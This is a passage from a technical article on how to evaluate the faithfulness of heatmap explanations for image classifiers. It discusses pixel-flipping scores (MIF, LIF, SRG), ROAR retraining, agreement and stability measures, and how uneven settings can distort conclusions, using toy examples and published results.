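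The results fit this account. The differences between methods grew with the R-OMS score under MIF (correlation 0.88) and shrank with it under LIF (-0.92). MIF rankings agreed fully in the set-ups with the highest R-OMS scores. A further problem with LIF is that it leaves the most room for improvement when the R-OMS score is low, which is also when the network handles the altered pictures worst. In the set-ups with the lowest R-OMS scores, the random order even beat established methods.

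### Why SRG cancels the random-order score

Blücher and colleagues therefore combine MIF and LIF into one measure, symmetric relevance gain (SRG). Let R be the area for a random order. A heatmap's improvement over random is R - MIF when the most influential patches go first, and LIF - R when the least influential go first. Adding the two gives

SRG = (R - MIF) + (LIF - R) = LIF - MIF.

R drops out, so it doesn't need to be calculated. A random heatmap scores zero on average because the reverse of a random order is also random, so both have expected area R. If the target score is a probability, the theoretical maximum is 1 regardless of R.

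In the toy example with zero filling, R is 1.08. The order 1, 2, 3 has a MIF area of 0.5. Removing the pixels in reverse order gives the scores 2, 3, 2 and 0, so the LIF area is 1.75 and the SRG is 1.25. The order 1, 3, 2 has a MIF area of 0.75, a LIF area of 1.25 and an SRG of 0.5. The order 2, 1, 3 has the same MIF area but a larger LIF area of 1.5, so LIF can separate maps that MIF cannot.

SRG reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 set-ups to 7, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. The scores also varied less. Across the set-ups, the variance of LRP's score was 0.0005 for SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the MIF improvement and 0.0128 for the LIF improvement.

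This is a large improvement, but the subtraction removes only the part of the score that a random order shares. A grey patch that makes the network predict "crossword puzzle" can still change which patch seems most important. With a filling of 1, both toy orders have an SRG of 0.5, so SRG doesn't separate them any better than MIF does.

Consistent rankings are also not necessarily correct, since ranking the methods alphabetically would give the same result in all 40 set-ups. The better argument for SRG is that it uses both ends of the heatmap and has a meaningful zero. The benchmark also shows that SRG is less sensitive to the tested settings, at least for two versions of one network.

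### Do removal-based methods have an advantage?

Blücher and colleagues used SRG for a final comparison on the standard ResNet-50, with 25 patches and inpainting from the surrounding pixels. As a check, they repeated it with diffusion inpainting and measured only the MIF improvement, R - MIF. The table shows both results. The removal-based methods used different fillings in the two columns, except for the Shapley values with average colour.

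| Method | SRG, simple inpainting | R - MIF, diffusion inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, best filling shown | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Shapley values, average colour | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Removing one patch from the full picture | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Gradient, averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Gradient | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Adding one patch to an empty picture | 0.25 | 0.19 |
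| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Shapley values rank first in both columns. But they are computed by removing patches and recording the score, which is also how the test works, so the comparison could be biased towards them.

Part of the advantage comes from using the same filling for the map and the test. The Shapley values that scored 0.47 used the same inpainting as the test, while those based on average colour scored 0.40. Across the four fillings used for both maps and tests, a matching filling was best in three cases and almost tied for best in the other. Even the worst mismatch beat LRP by 0.05, and Blücher and colleagues conclude that the filling does not dominate the result.

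Besides the filling, Shapley values and the test share the same 25 patches and the same class probability, or its logarithm. LRP doesn't use these patches. It gives each pixel a number, and the researchers had to average these numbers within each patch. In the column for diffusion inpainting, a filling that none of the Shapley maps used, LRP lies between the two Shapley versions, only 0.01 from the better one. The published tables give no margins of error, so this gap is too small to support a ranking.

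There is a good argument that some advantage for Shapley values is legitimate, because faithfulness concerns changes in the classifier's score, and a method that measures such changes directly should do well. The result shows that Shapley values are good at predicting the effects of removing these patches from this network. It is much weaker evidence that they describe the network's internal computation better than LRP does. Shapley values also require far more computation than LRP.

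A removal order can score highly without explaining the prediction. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues cite an example in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), from earlier work by Wang and Wang, who optimised the test score directly. The resulting removal orders changed the prediction as much as possible but no longer served to explain it. For the toy classifier, one could try all six orders and keep the best. A method tuned to pixel flipping should therefore also pass a different kind of test.

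### Choosing the settings that produce a winner

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) show in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* how easily someone could exploit these choices. They compared three methods on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, using MIF area, where lower is better. The two columns differ only in whether removed pixels were replaced with random noise or blur.

| Method | Random noise | Blur |
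|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient (saliency) | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moves from last place to first, replacing the gradient. Both ways of filling in the removed pixels are common in published work, so a reader would have no reason to suspect either one.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched systematically for favourable settings. Their options were three patch sizes, three fillings (two kinds of noise, and blur) and whether to normalise the heatmap, for 18 combinations in total. On PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first. One combination gave LRP 43.53, ahead of Kernel SHAP at 45.30 and the gradient at 47.42. Another put the gradient first with 19.61, and a third put Kernel SHAP first with 19.55.

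The search had less effect on ImageNet. The gradient stayed first in every combination the researchers selected to favour a particular method, but the gaps shrank. In the combination meant to favour Kernel SHAP, the three scores ranged only from 74.21 to 74.93.

They also chose the best settings for each method separately, which reduced LRP's area on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86. This drop probably overstates the effect, because the areas appear to be sums over all removal steps. Larger patches mean fewer steps, so the total can fall without any change in the quality of the heatmap. Comparisons between methods under the same settings do not have this problem, so they are more convincing evidence of manipulation.

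As a remedy, the researchers propose ranking the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. With three methods, the best gets 0, the middle one 1/3 and the worst 2/3. Averaged over four collections of pictures, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. LRP and Kernel SHAP did only slightly better than a method that always came in the middle, which would score 0.33. Averaging the ranks makes it harder to favour one method by choosing the settings, but here it mostly shows that no method was clearly the best.

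This remedy also requires researchers to decide which settings are reasonable, and adding several similar kinds of noise would give noise more weight in the average. The ranks depend on which other methods are compared, and the number of test runs grows quickly with every new setting. Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend publishing the ranking for each collection as well as the overall average, because an average can hide that a method does very well on one kind of picture and badly on another. They removed parts only in order from most to least important, so their study doesn't show whether SRG would have resisted the same manipulation.

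### Retraining the network after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test that takes more computation but tries to solve the problem of unfamiliar pictures by training a new network on them. They make heatmaps for the whole data set, including the training pictures, replace the highest-ranked pixels in each picture and train the network again from scratch. If the heatmaps found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than one trained on pictures with pixels removed at random.

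Researchers still use ROAR, even though many popular methods surprisingly did no better than random on it. Sarpong and Commey call it one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for how removing pixels changes the pictures, though the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses it as evidence for a new method on CIFAR-10. With half the pixels removed according to that method, the retrained network's accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than for any other method in the comparison.

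Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR's scores can be misleading because retraining changes what the test measures. Suppose a cat classifier relies entirely on the ears, although the whiskers would be enough to recognise a cat. A correct heatmap highlights the ears. When the ears are removed, a new network can learn to use the whiskers and be just as accurate. The test then gives the heatmap a poor score, even though the heatmap was right about the original network.

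They also describe a problem with the signs of the numbers. Suppose 100 photographs show an animal with a collar, 60 of them dogs and 40 of them cats, and the classifier treats a collar as evidence for "dog". The collar gets a positive number in the dog pictures and a negative one in the cat pictures. ROAR removes the highest numbers first, so the collar can disappear from the dog pictures and remain in the cat pictures. If it does, the share of animals with a visible collar that are cats rises from 40% to 100%, and the new network can learn to identify cats by their collars.

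Cai and colleagues prove that removing such shared features makes them more informative if they are removed from one class and left in the other. In the extended version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), they show examples with handwritten digits. After the highest-ranked 90% of pixels were removed, the remaining pixels of a 7 looked something like a 1, and those of a 9 looked something like a 4. A new network could learn that these shapes stand for 7 and 9.

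### Keeping the important pixels instead

One way to reduce this problem is to keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest. A good heatmap should then lead to high accuracy. The table gives the percentage accuracy of retrained networks when only a tenth of the pixels remain. SmoothGrad is the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the picture.

| Heatmap | MNIST, lowest tenth kept | MNIST, highest tenth kept | CIFAR-10, lowest tenth kept | CIFAR-10, highest tenth kept |
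|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6 | 78.6 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| Gradient | 88.9 | 94.4 | 74.1 | 72.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3 | 97.3 | 84.2 | 83.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.0 | 99.0 | 79.5 | 83.9 |

The columns for the lowest tenth show the ROAR results, where lower accuracy is better, and all three methods do worse than random. In the columns for the highest tenth, where higher accuracy is better, all three beat random and Integrated Gradients does best.

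Neither kind of column is enough to judge a method by itself. On MNIST, the network reaches almost full accuracy whether it keeps the tenth of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranks highest or the tenth it ranks lowest, so both ends of the ranking contain enough information to recognise a digit. The extended version recommends comparing the two results for each method, since the highest pixels should be more useful than the lowest. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients passes this check (83.9 against 79.5), while the gradient and SmoothGrad narrowly fail it.

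Keeping pixels does not prevent the leak that Rong and colleagues found. The selected pixels depend on the original network's prediction, so some of the 99.0% could come from their arrangement rather than their content.

Cai and colleagues also propose retraining only the network's last layer, to save time and stay closer to the original network. The earlier layers keep their weights, so the network cannot learn entirely new features such as the whiskers. With a tenth of the training pictures and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They measure accuracy when the highest-ranked pixels remain, and again after removing the pixels with the largest numbers of either sign. They then take the area between the two accuracy curves.

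On ImageNet, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients had the largest area, about 30 for both a ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a type of vision transformer. The ordinary version scored 21.5 for the ResNet-50 but only 3.3 for the transformer, hardly better than random. Cai and colleagues suggest that opposing effects may cancel out along the straight line the method follows from the baseline to the input. For example, for the function (x1 - x2)² with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the method gives both features a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the result.

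Their case for the new tests has a weakness. Based on the theory behind each method, they expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient, and they treat agreement with this order as a sign that a test works. But if the test is supposed to check the theory, agreement with the theory can't also validate the test. The argument about the collar supports the new tests better, because it is about a specific error in ROAR that exists whichever method ranks first.

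The results also conflict with those from pixel flipping. Averaging over noisy copies raised the score of Integrated Gradients in Cai and colleagues' test on a ResNet-50, but it lowered the method's SRG from 0.23 to 0.12 in Blücher and colleagues' test. Averaging over noise therefore doesn't improve Integrated Gradients on every test of faithfulness, but the experiments differ in patch size, baseline and treatment of signs, so they don't show which result is wrong.

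### Small changes instead of missing patches

Nieradzik and colleagues try to avoid both unfamiliar pictures and retraining. They start with an adversarial example, a picture with the smallest change that leads the network to choose another class. They then restore the original pixels in the order given by the heatmap. If the heatmap is good, the probability of the original class should recover quickly.

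The altered picture has no grey squares that the network could misclassify as an object. Nieradzik and colleagues tested 16 heatmap methods on 15 combinations of data set and network, and SmoothGrad ranked first. They report that their test ranked the methods more consistently than deletion and insertion did, and that it was the only test to pass all their checks with deliberately uninformative maps.

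However, the test changes pixels with the fast gradient sign method, so it measures something different from removal. In its standard form, the method moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that lowers the score. With a step of 0.5, the toy picture becomes (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) and its score falls to 0.5. Restoring any one patch raises the score by 0.5, so all six orders produce the same curve (0.5, 1, 1.5, 2), whereas black filling showed a clear difference between them.

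For small steps, the gain from restoring a pixel is roughly proportional to the size of its gradient. Gradient-based heatmaps may therefore have an advantage here, as Shapley values may have in removal tests. This could partly explain SmoothGrad's success. The result is useful for finding where a network is sensitive to tiny changes, but it does not establish which parts of the picture contain the evidence for its decision.

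### Comparing a heatmap with its own reverse

Even when pixels are always removed in the same way, a single score is weak evidence of how good a heatmap is. A MIF area of 0.3 might be excellent for one picture and average for another, depending on how quickly the classifier's score falls when patches are removed at random. The usual correction is to subtract the score of a random heatmap, but a single random order may be unusually good or bad.

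*Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) takes a heatmap's score and subtracts the score of the same heatmap with its ranking reversed. For pixel flipping, this is the same idea as SRG, but the correction also works with other measures, such as how well a heatmap locates an object. It needs only two evaluations per heatmap, the same as a comparison with one random map.

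They checked the correction on two small data tables with 10 and 9 features, where a computer could evaluate every possible ranking (3,628,800 for 10 features). For the larger table, the corrected scores put 85% of pairs of rankings in the same order as the original scores. Subtracting random scores required more than six random rankings per heatmap to do as well.

This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because it draws new random rankings for each heatmap. If all heatmaps for a picture shared one random ranking, the subtraction would lower their scores by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. The correction is most useful for judging whether one heatmap is better than average for its picture, since an average ranking scores close to zero.

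Eiras-Franco and colleagues also tested how reliable the corrected measure is. A reliable measure should change little after a slight disturbance to the picture or the network, and clearly after a severe one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of pixel flipping on ImageNet rose from 0.634 with one random map to 0.849 with the reversed map. The correction made almost no difference to two measures of how well a heatmap locates an object, and one of them became slightly less reliable.

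Comparing a map with its reverse corrects for how easy or hard a picture is, but not for a poor filling, because both maps use the same one. In the toy example, when removed patches are filled with brightness 1, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 differ from their reverses by the same amount. Only another filling, such as black, reveals that the third patch had been lowering the score.

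## Agreement across methods, altered images and retrained models

An easier way to check heatmaps is to compare them with one another. Researchers compare two methods on one picture, one method on two versions of a picture, or one method on two networks, and they often treat agreement as a reason to trust the heatmaps. But each comparison changes the method, the picture or the network, and a correct heatmap may have to change as a result.

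### How to measure agreement

Rank correlation compares how two maps rank their patches by value. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Overlap measures use only the top of the ranking. The simplest is the share of top patches that two maps have in common. Many studies instead report intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both top sets divided by the number in at least one. IoU gives lower figures. For example, two maps that share half of their top pixels have an IoU of a third. For the top 5% of pixels, two unrelated maps have an IoU of about 0.03.

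Structural similarity (SSIM), a measure from image processing, compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of two maps as if they were pictures. Unlike the other two measures, it depends on scale. If we double every number in a map, its rank correlation and overlap with the original remain perfect, but the SSIM drops to about 0.64 (ignoring two small constants in the formula).

Whether two maps agree can depend on the measure used to compare them. For the toy picture (2, 1, 1), the Shapley map with a black baseline is (1.83, 0.83, -0.67) and the LRP-alpha-beta map is (2.67, 1.33, -2). Both rank the patches 1, 2, 3, so their rank correlation is 1. But the two patches with the largest absolute values are 1 and 2 in the Shapley map and 1 and 3 in the LRP map, so the overlap is one half.

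Measured agreement between methods also depends on the threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of image classifiers for malaria diagnosis, marks the pixels on which two methods agree or disagree. A setting k determines how far above the mean a pixel's value must be to count. Raising k from 0.5 to 2 leaves only the strongest disagreements, so the methods seem to conflict less even though their heatmaps have not changed. It also makes the condition for agreement stricter.

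### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most considered methods to disagree if their top features differed, had opposite signs or came in a different order. All but one thought that the numbers different methods assign to features were not comparable.

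The "disagreement problem" is that practitioners regularly get conflicting explanations of the same prediction and have no established way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

One interviewee described two explanations of the same loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy made the denial more likely and one in which it made the denial less likely. The interviewee said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. Choosing an explanation because it is more sensible would be a mistake, because it would make the model look sensible whether or not it was.

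Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. Methods disagree to a similar degree on images. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson applied LIME and a method that covers one square at a time to the average prediction of 60 networks. The two sets of heatmaps had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.6, even though both methods work by covering parts of the image.

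### Should different methods agree?

The two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measured the effects of different changes to the picture. The first method set squares of three sizes to zero and left the rest of the picture visible. LIME filled irregular superpixels with the picture's average colour and hid about 30% of them at a time.

Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that two methods are comparable before saying that they disagree. One first confirms that both explain the same score and use the same patches, then compares their baselines and their rules for filling in hidden features. One then estimates each method's approximation error by comparing its result with that of a run that uses more computation. The methods disagree in substance only if all of this matches. A comparison between a plain gradient map and Kernel SHAP fails this check immediately.

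The toy picture shows why. Its gradient map and Shapley map are both correct, but the gradient, (1, 1, -1), gives the first two patches equal values, while the Shapley map gives the first patch more than twice the value of the second, mainly because the first patch is twice as bright.

One could object that this excuses every method, since each is right about its own quantity. Users also rarely want to know the average effect of a patch over all selections with a grey filling; they want to know whether the network relies on the lungs. The objection has some force, and the best response is to make the claim more precise. If one method highlights the lungs and another highlights a metal marker, "the network relies on the lungs" is too vague for either map to test. Researchers can directly check a more specific claim, such as "covering the marker leaves the pneumonia score unchanged".

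Two methods could also agree closely because both highlight the main object, even if neither explains why the network preferred one class to another. *CASE* (2025) compared each method's heatmaps for a picture's two most likely classes. On VGG, the two maps overlapped by more than 50% for most methods.

Developers can even train a network so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how they can control the amount of disagreement during training. Such agreement can come from a simpler network. If we remove the ReLU from the toy classifier, for example, LRP-0, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley values with a black baseline all give (2, 1, -1), because the score has become a simple sum. But training for agreement does not guarantee that the network becomes simpler in this way, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the maps are right.

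### Changes that a map should ignore or follow

Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, distinguish two kinds of change to an image. Let Φ(f, x) be the heatmap for classifier f and image x. If a change t only affects colour or brightness, the heatmap should stay the same, which they call invariance: Φ(f, t(x)) = Φ(f, x). If t moves the contents of the image, as a rotation or a mirror flip does, the heatmap should move in the same way, which they call equivariance: Φ(f, t(x)) = t(Φ(f, x)).

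Both conditions assume that the classifier treats the two versions of an image alike, but the toy classifier does not. Mirroring (2, 1, 1) gives (1, 1, 2), which lowers the score from 2 to 0 because the brightest patch now counts against the class. Mirroring the original LRP-0 map would give (-1, 1, 2), but the correct LRP-0 map for the new image is (0, 0, 0). The map fails the equivariance test because it is faithful to an asymmetrical classifier. A stability test therefore has to check whether the classifier's score changed, and studies differ in how closely they check this.

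Lago and colleagues compared heatmaps of synthetic mammograms at different X-ray doses and angles. Heatmap similarity, measured by SSIM, IoU and other metrics, fluctuated noticeably while the detector's accuracy remained stable. They interpret this as inconsistency in the heatmap methods. However, accuracy is calculated over a whole set of images, so individual scores can change without affecting it. A detector might find the same lesion with a confidence of 0.95 at a high dose and 0.6 at a low dose. Both detections would be correct, but a faithful heatmap could differ between the two images.

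In their fidelity test, they covered the most highlighted region of a mammogram and ran the detector again. In one example, the prediction stayed the same but the heatmap changed considerably, which they took as a sign of higher fidelity. In their consistency test, however, a heatmap that changes while the detector's performance stays the same counts against the method. Covering a region is a bigger change than a slight rotation, but without the confidence scores it is hard to say whether either change in the heatmap was justified. Under pixel flipping, the example would even count against the heatmap, because covering its most highlighted region did not change the prediction.

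Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, check the predicted class for every picture. They alter pictures by, for example, flipping them or changing their contrast, and then sort the results into two groups. If the predicted class stays the same, the heatmap should too, so "consistency" is the average SSIM between the two maps after reversing any movement. If the class changes, the heatmap should also change, so "sensitivity" is the average of 1 - SSIM. The second group also includes comparisons between a finished network and earlier stages of its training. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two figures:

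COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity).

A heatmap that shows the same red disc for every image has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. COSE is therefore a clear improvement on tests that measure only stability.

Daroya and colleagues tested seven methods on eight networks and five image datasets. GradCAM had the highest average score, 64.7%, followed by a blur-based version of Integrated Gradients at 63.2%. But on a dataset of 200 bird species, GradCAM scored 44.0% with a ResNet-50, compared with 60.1% for ordinary Integrated Gradients. GradCAM highlights broad areas, such as a bird's chest, which may barely change when the network switches between similar species.

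A single COSE value does not show whether consistency or sensitivity is weak, because a consistency of 0.9 with a sensitivity of 0.5 gives the same value as the reverse. The predicted class is also a crude summary of what the classifier did. If a change to the image lowers the cat logit from 9 to 3 and "cat" still wins, any change in the heatmap lowers COSE. If "cat" and "dog" are nearly tied, a negligible change to the image can reverse them, and COSE is then lower unless the heatmap changes clearly.

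Tětková and Hansen used the probability of the class, which is closer to the score. They gradually increased each change to a picture and recorded how far the probability fell and how well the new heatmap correlated with the original. They divided the area under the correlation curve by the area under the probability curve. A result below 1 means the heatmap was less stable than the probability. The table gives their results for 391 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. Each LRP row names the rule used for the convolutional layers. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass.

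| Method | Brightness | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 1.005 | 0.819 |
| Deconvolution | 0.975 | 0.434 |
| LRP-z+ | 0.923 | 0.796 |
| LRP-alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | 0.662 | 0.691 |
| LRP-gamma (γ = 0.25) | 0.632 | 0.480 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.478 | 0.209 |
| Gradient | 0.468 | 0.127 |
| Gradient times input | 0.330 | 0.126 |

The three versions of LRP differ almost as much as some separate methods do, so LRP is stable only under certain rules. Training the network on altered images barely changed the brightness results. The gradient's low score for rotation may be partly an artefact of rotating the image, which blends neighbouring pixels. Gradient values vary sharply from pixel to pixel, so their fine detail cannot line up exactly afterwards.

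Guided Backprop was the most stable method in this study, with the highest figures in both columns, but it did poorly at pixel flipping, which tests faithfulness. The LRP versions did well on both stability and faithfulness. Earlier work suggests that Guided Backprop largely reconstructs the input image whatever the network has learned, which would explain its stability.

Even the probability may stay nearly the same when the classifier's evidence changes substantially. With two classes, halving the logit lead from 10 to 5 lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993. Dividing by the stability of the logit would be a better check for heatmaps that explain the logit.

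Tan (2025), in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, measures whether the superpixels that most affect a classifier's confidence also most affect the heatmap. Tan covers random groups of superpixels, 5,000 times per picture, and records how much the confidence changes and how similar the new heatmap is to the original. From these records, Tan calculates how strongly each superpixel affects the confidence and the heatmap, then computes the rank correlation between the two sets of values.

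LRP averaged 0.609 with a small network on handwritten digits. With a ResNet-18 on the colour pictures of CIFAR-10, it scored -0.012, no better than random heatmaps, while DeepLIFT scored 0.351. Both the pictures and the network changed, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the drop. A different LRP rule might also have given a different result. Tan acknowledges the usual objection that covered pictures are unlike the training data.

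A patch with a large effect on the score may not have a large effect on the heatmap. Blacking out the second toy patch halves the score from 2 to 1, while the LRP-0 map changes from (2, 1, -1) to (2, 0, -1). The map correctly shows the loss of that patch, but the order of the values is unchanged, so the rank correlation between the two maps is 1.

### When equally accurate networks have different maps

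The third comparison keeps the method and the picture fixed and changes the network. Re Depaolini and Hasson studied networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They froze six pretrained networks and added a small component to each that turned its features into a rating. They trained this component ten times per network, with different random starting values and different training pictures. They then pruned each variant by removing channels from its last convolutional layer as long as this reduced its error on the test pictures.

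For each of 138 test pictures, ten GradCAM heatmaps were made per network and all 45 pairs were compared. The table shows these results next to the networks' accuracy, measured by the correlation between predicted and human ratings. The third column gives this correlation after controlling for ratings of picture quality.

| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy beyond quality | Correlation of heatmaps | IoU of top 5% |
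|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.46 |

Much of the agreement within each network comes from the design of the experiment. GradCAM computes a weighted sum of a late layer's feature maps, and these maps are the same in all ten variants because the network is frozen. GradCAM's heatmaps are also coarse and smooth, so they overlap easily. The high correlations show that the retrained components use the frozen features in similar ways, but they don't show whether retraining the whole network would preserve this agreement.

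Networks with more stable heatmaps also did not make better predictions. The two VGG networks had almost perfectly stable maps, but they predicted authenticity only to the extent that it coincides with picture quality. A psychologist who trusted those maps because they were stable would be studying judgments of picture quality instead of authenticity.

Agreement between different networks was much weaker. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each network's ten GradCAM maps and found low to moderate correlations between the averages for different networks. When they made maps by covering small squares of the image instead, using one variant per network, the correlations were close to zero except between the two VGG networks, at 0.35. LIME maps also had low correlations across networks, but those for variants of the same network had a correlation of about 0.85, so sampling error is unlikely to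 explain the differences between networks. Each network might still react differently to covered patches, which would make the maps differ even if the networks used the same evidence.

Equally accurate models can make their predictions for different reasons. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. Suppose the first two patches of every toy picture are equally bright, so x1 = x2. A classifier with the score 2 × x1 and another with the score 2 × x2 then agree on every picture, so testing on ordinary pictures cannot tell them apart. But the correct heatmap gives all the credit to the first patch for one classifier and to the second patch for the other.

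Another network's heatmap does not contradict a claim about one particular network. But if the claim is about people or diseases, such as "people judge authenticity by the eyes", different maps from equally accurate networks are a serious problem, because the conclusion would depend on which network was chosen. Re Depaolini and Hasson therefore consider such heatmaps weak evidence about human judgment. Averaging the predictions of all 60 variants raised accuracy to 0.73, which fits the idea that the networks use partly different information, although averaging also cancels random errors.

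The same difficulty appears in medicine. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* cites work by Arun and colleagues in which the XRAI method gave the most repeatable heatmaps on one network design but performed differently on another. Reproducibility across designs was consistently low.

### Redundant features and the reliability index

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these comparisons in an Explanation Reliability Index. The index is based on drift, the average distance between the explanations before and after a small change. The change may be slight noise, a later stage of training, a shift in the data or the merging of redundant features. The index is 1 / (1 + drift), so no drift gives 1 and a drift of 1 gives 0.5.

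Two features are redundant if they carry the same information, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Sengupta and colleagues argue that merging redundant features should not change the explanation, and that methods such as SHAP violate this requirement because they redistribute importance among the copies.

Part of this failure comes from how the test is defined. Suppose a score is x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are the brightnesses of two patches and both equal 1. With a black baseline, the Shapley values are (1, 1). If one patch takes over the content of both, its value is 2. The test deletes the second number from the original explanation and compares the remaining 1 with 2, which gives a drift of 1 and an index of 0.5. If we add the two original numbers instead, there is no drift.

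Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 if a cat's whiskers and at least one ear are visible, and 0 otherwise. In a photograph with one visible ear, the ear and the whiskers each get a Shapley value of 1/2. With two visible ears, each ear gets 1/6 and the whiskers get 2/3. A critic can object that the ears' combined share fell from 1/2 to 1/3 even though the second ear took away no evidence. A defender of Shapley values can reply that the whiskers deserve more credit because they are now the only part the classifier cannot do without. Both positions are reasonable, and they differ on whether a feature should count as less important when it has a substitute.

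SHAP had less redundancy drift than Integrated Gradients on brain recordings (0.91 against 0.97), movement sensors (0.76 against 1.00) and electricity demand (0.98 against 1.00), so the experiments do not show that Shapley values are especially prone to it. The SHAP figures also come from Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and not from the exact formula. The method that did best had zero drift throughout because its construction guarantees it.

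Sengupta and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients on images, using a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The index was 0.992 for noise, 0.987 for different stages of training and 0.812 for redundancy. Yet the maps mostly highlighted edges, and the score did not fall steadily when the top pixels were removed in order. An index of 0.992 is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the maps, because the corresponding drift of 0.008 is tiny if a typical pixel value is 1 and large if it is 0.001.

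Sengupta and colleagues also tested a constant explanation, which reached a perfect index although its top features were useless for prediction. Gradient times input had an index of only 0.21 for stability over time, but its top features accounted for 87% of the variation in the outcome. They conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The constant explanation supports the claim that reliability is not sufficient, but the result for gradient times input is evidence against the claim that it is necessary.

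### Why agreement does not settle faithfulness

Agreement between heatmaps is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. Two faithful maps must differ if they describe different scores, baselines or networks, or pictures to which the classifier responds differently. Maps that agree can also share a mistake or a blind spot. LRP-0, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP all return (2, 1, -1) for the toy picture with a black baseline, but their calculations are closely related and share a blind spot.

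Agreement between methods is stronger evidence that they are right when they make their errors independently. Suppose each of two methods has a 60% chance of picking the most important of ten patches and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If their errors are independent and both pick the same patch, there is about a 95% chance that it is the right one. If they always make the same errors, the chance remains 60%. LIME and Kernel SHAP are closer to the second case when both fill hidden patches with grey, because the network's reaction to grey squares can mislead both in the same way.

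## How uneven application undermines a conclusion

Researchers usually turn heatmaps into a claim about a classifier by putting several of them side by side. Suppose a researcher has X-rays from two hospitals. In the maps for the first hospital the lungs are red, and in the maps for the second the red is in a corner. She concludes that the network recognises pneumonia by the lungs at one hospital and by something else at the other. Her argument runs as follows:

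1. Each map reflects what changes the classifier's score.
2. She treated every image alike.
3. The images she shows represent the rest.
4. So a difference between the maps is a difference in how the classifier decides.

Pixel flipping and similar tests concern only the first premise. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complain that researchers too often fail to verify the first premise, that the method represents real properties of the model, and the third, that single examples represent the phenomenon they illustrate. The premise of even treatment gets less attention, perhaps because the finished figure doesn't show the settings used to make the heatmap.

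### One picture, two answers

The toy classifier shows how the conclusion can fail even though every map is faithful. Suppose two identical copies of the picture (2, 1, 1) are filed, one under each hospital. One assistant computes Shapley values for the first hospital's copy with a baseline of 0 and gets (1.83, 0.83, -0.67). Another uses a baseline of 1 for the second hospital's copy and gets (1, 0, 0). The second patch then has a value of 0.83 at the first hospital and 0 at the second, although the pictures are identical.

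Both maps are correct for their baselines. The picture and the classifier are the same, so the difference between 0.83 and 0 comes entirely from the procedure.

Adding more pictures would not correct the error. With a thousand copies per hospital, the averages for the second patch would still be 0.83 and 0, and the difference would be highly statistically significant. If the assistants had divided the pictures between them at random, both hospitals would have averaged about 0.42, and the mix-up would only have added noise. Uneven settings distort a study's conclusion most when they vary with the groups being compared.

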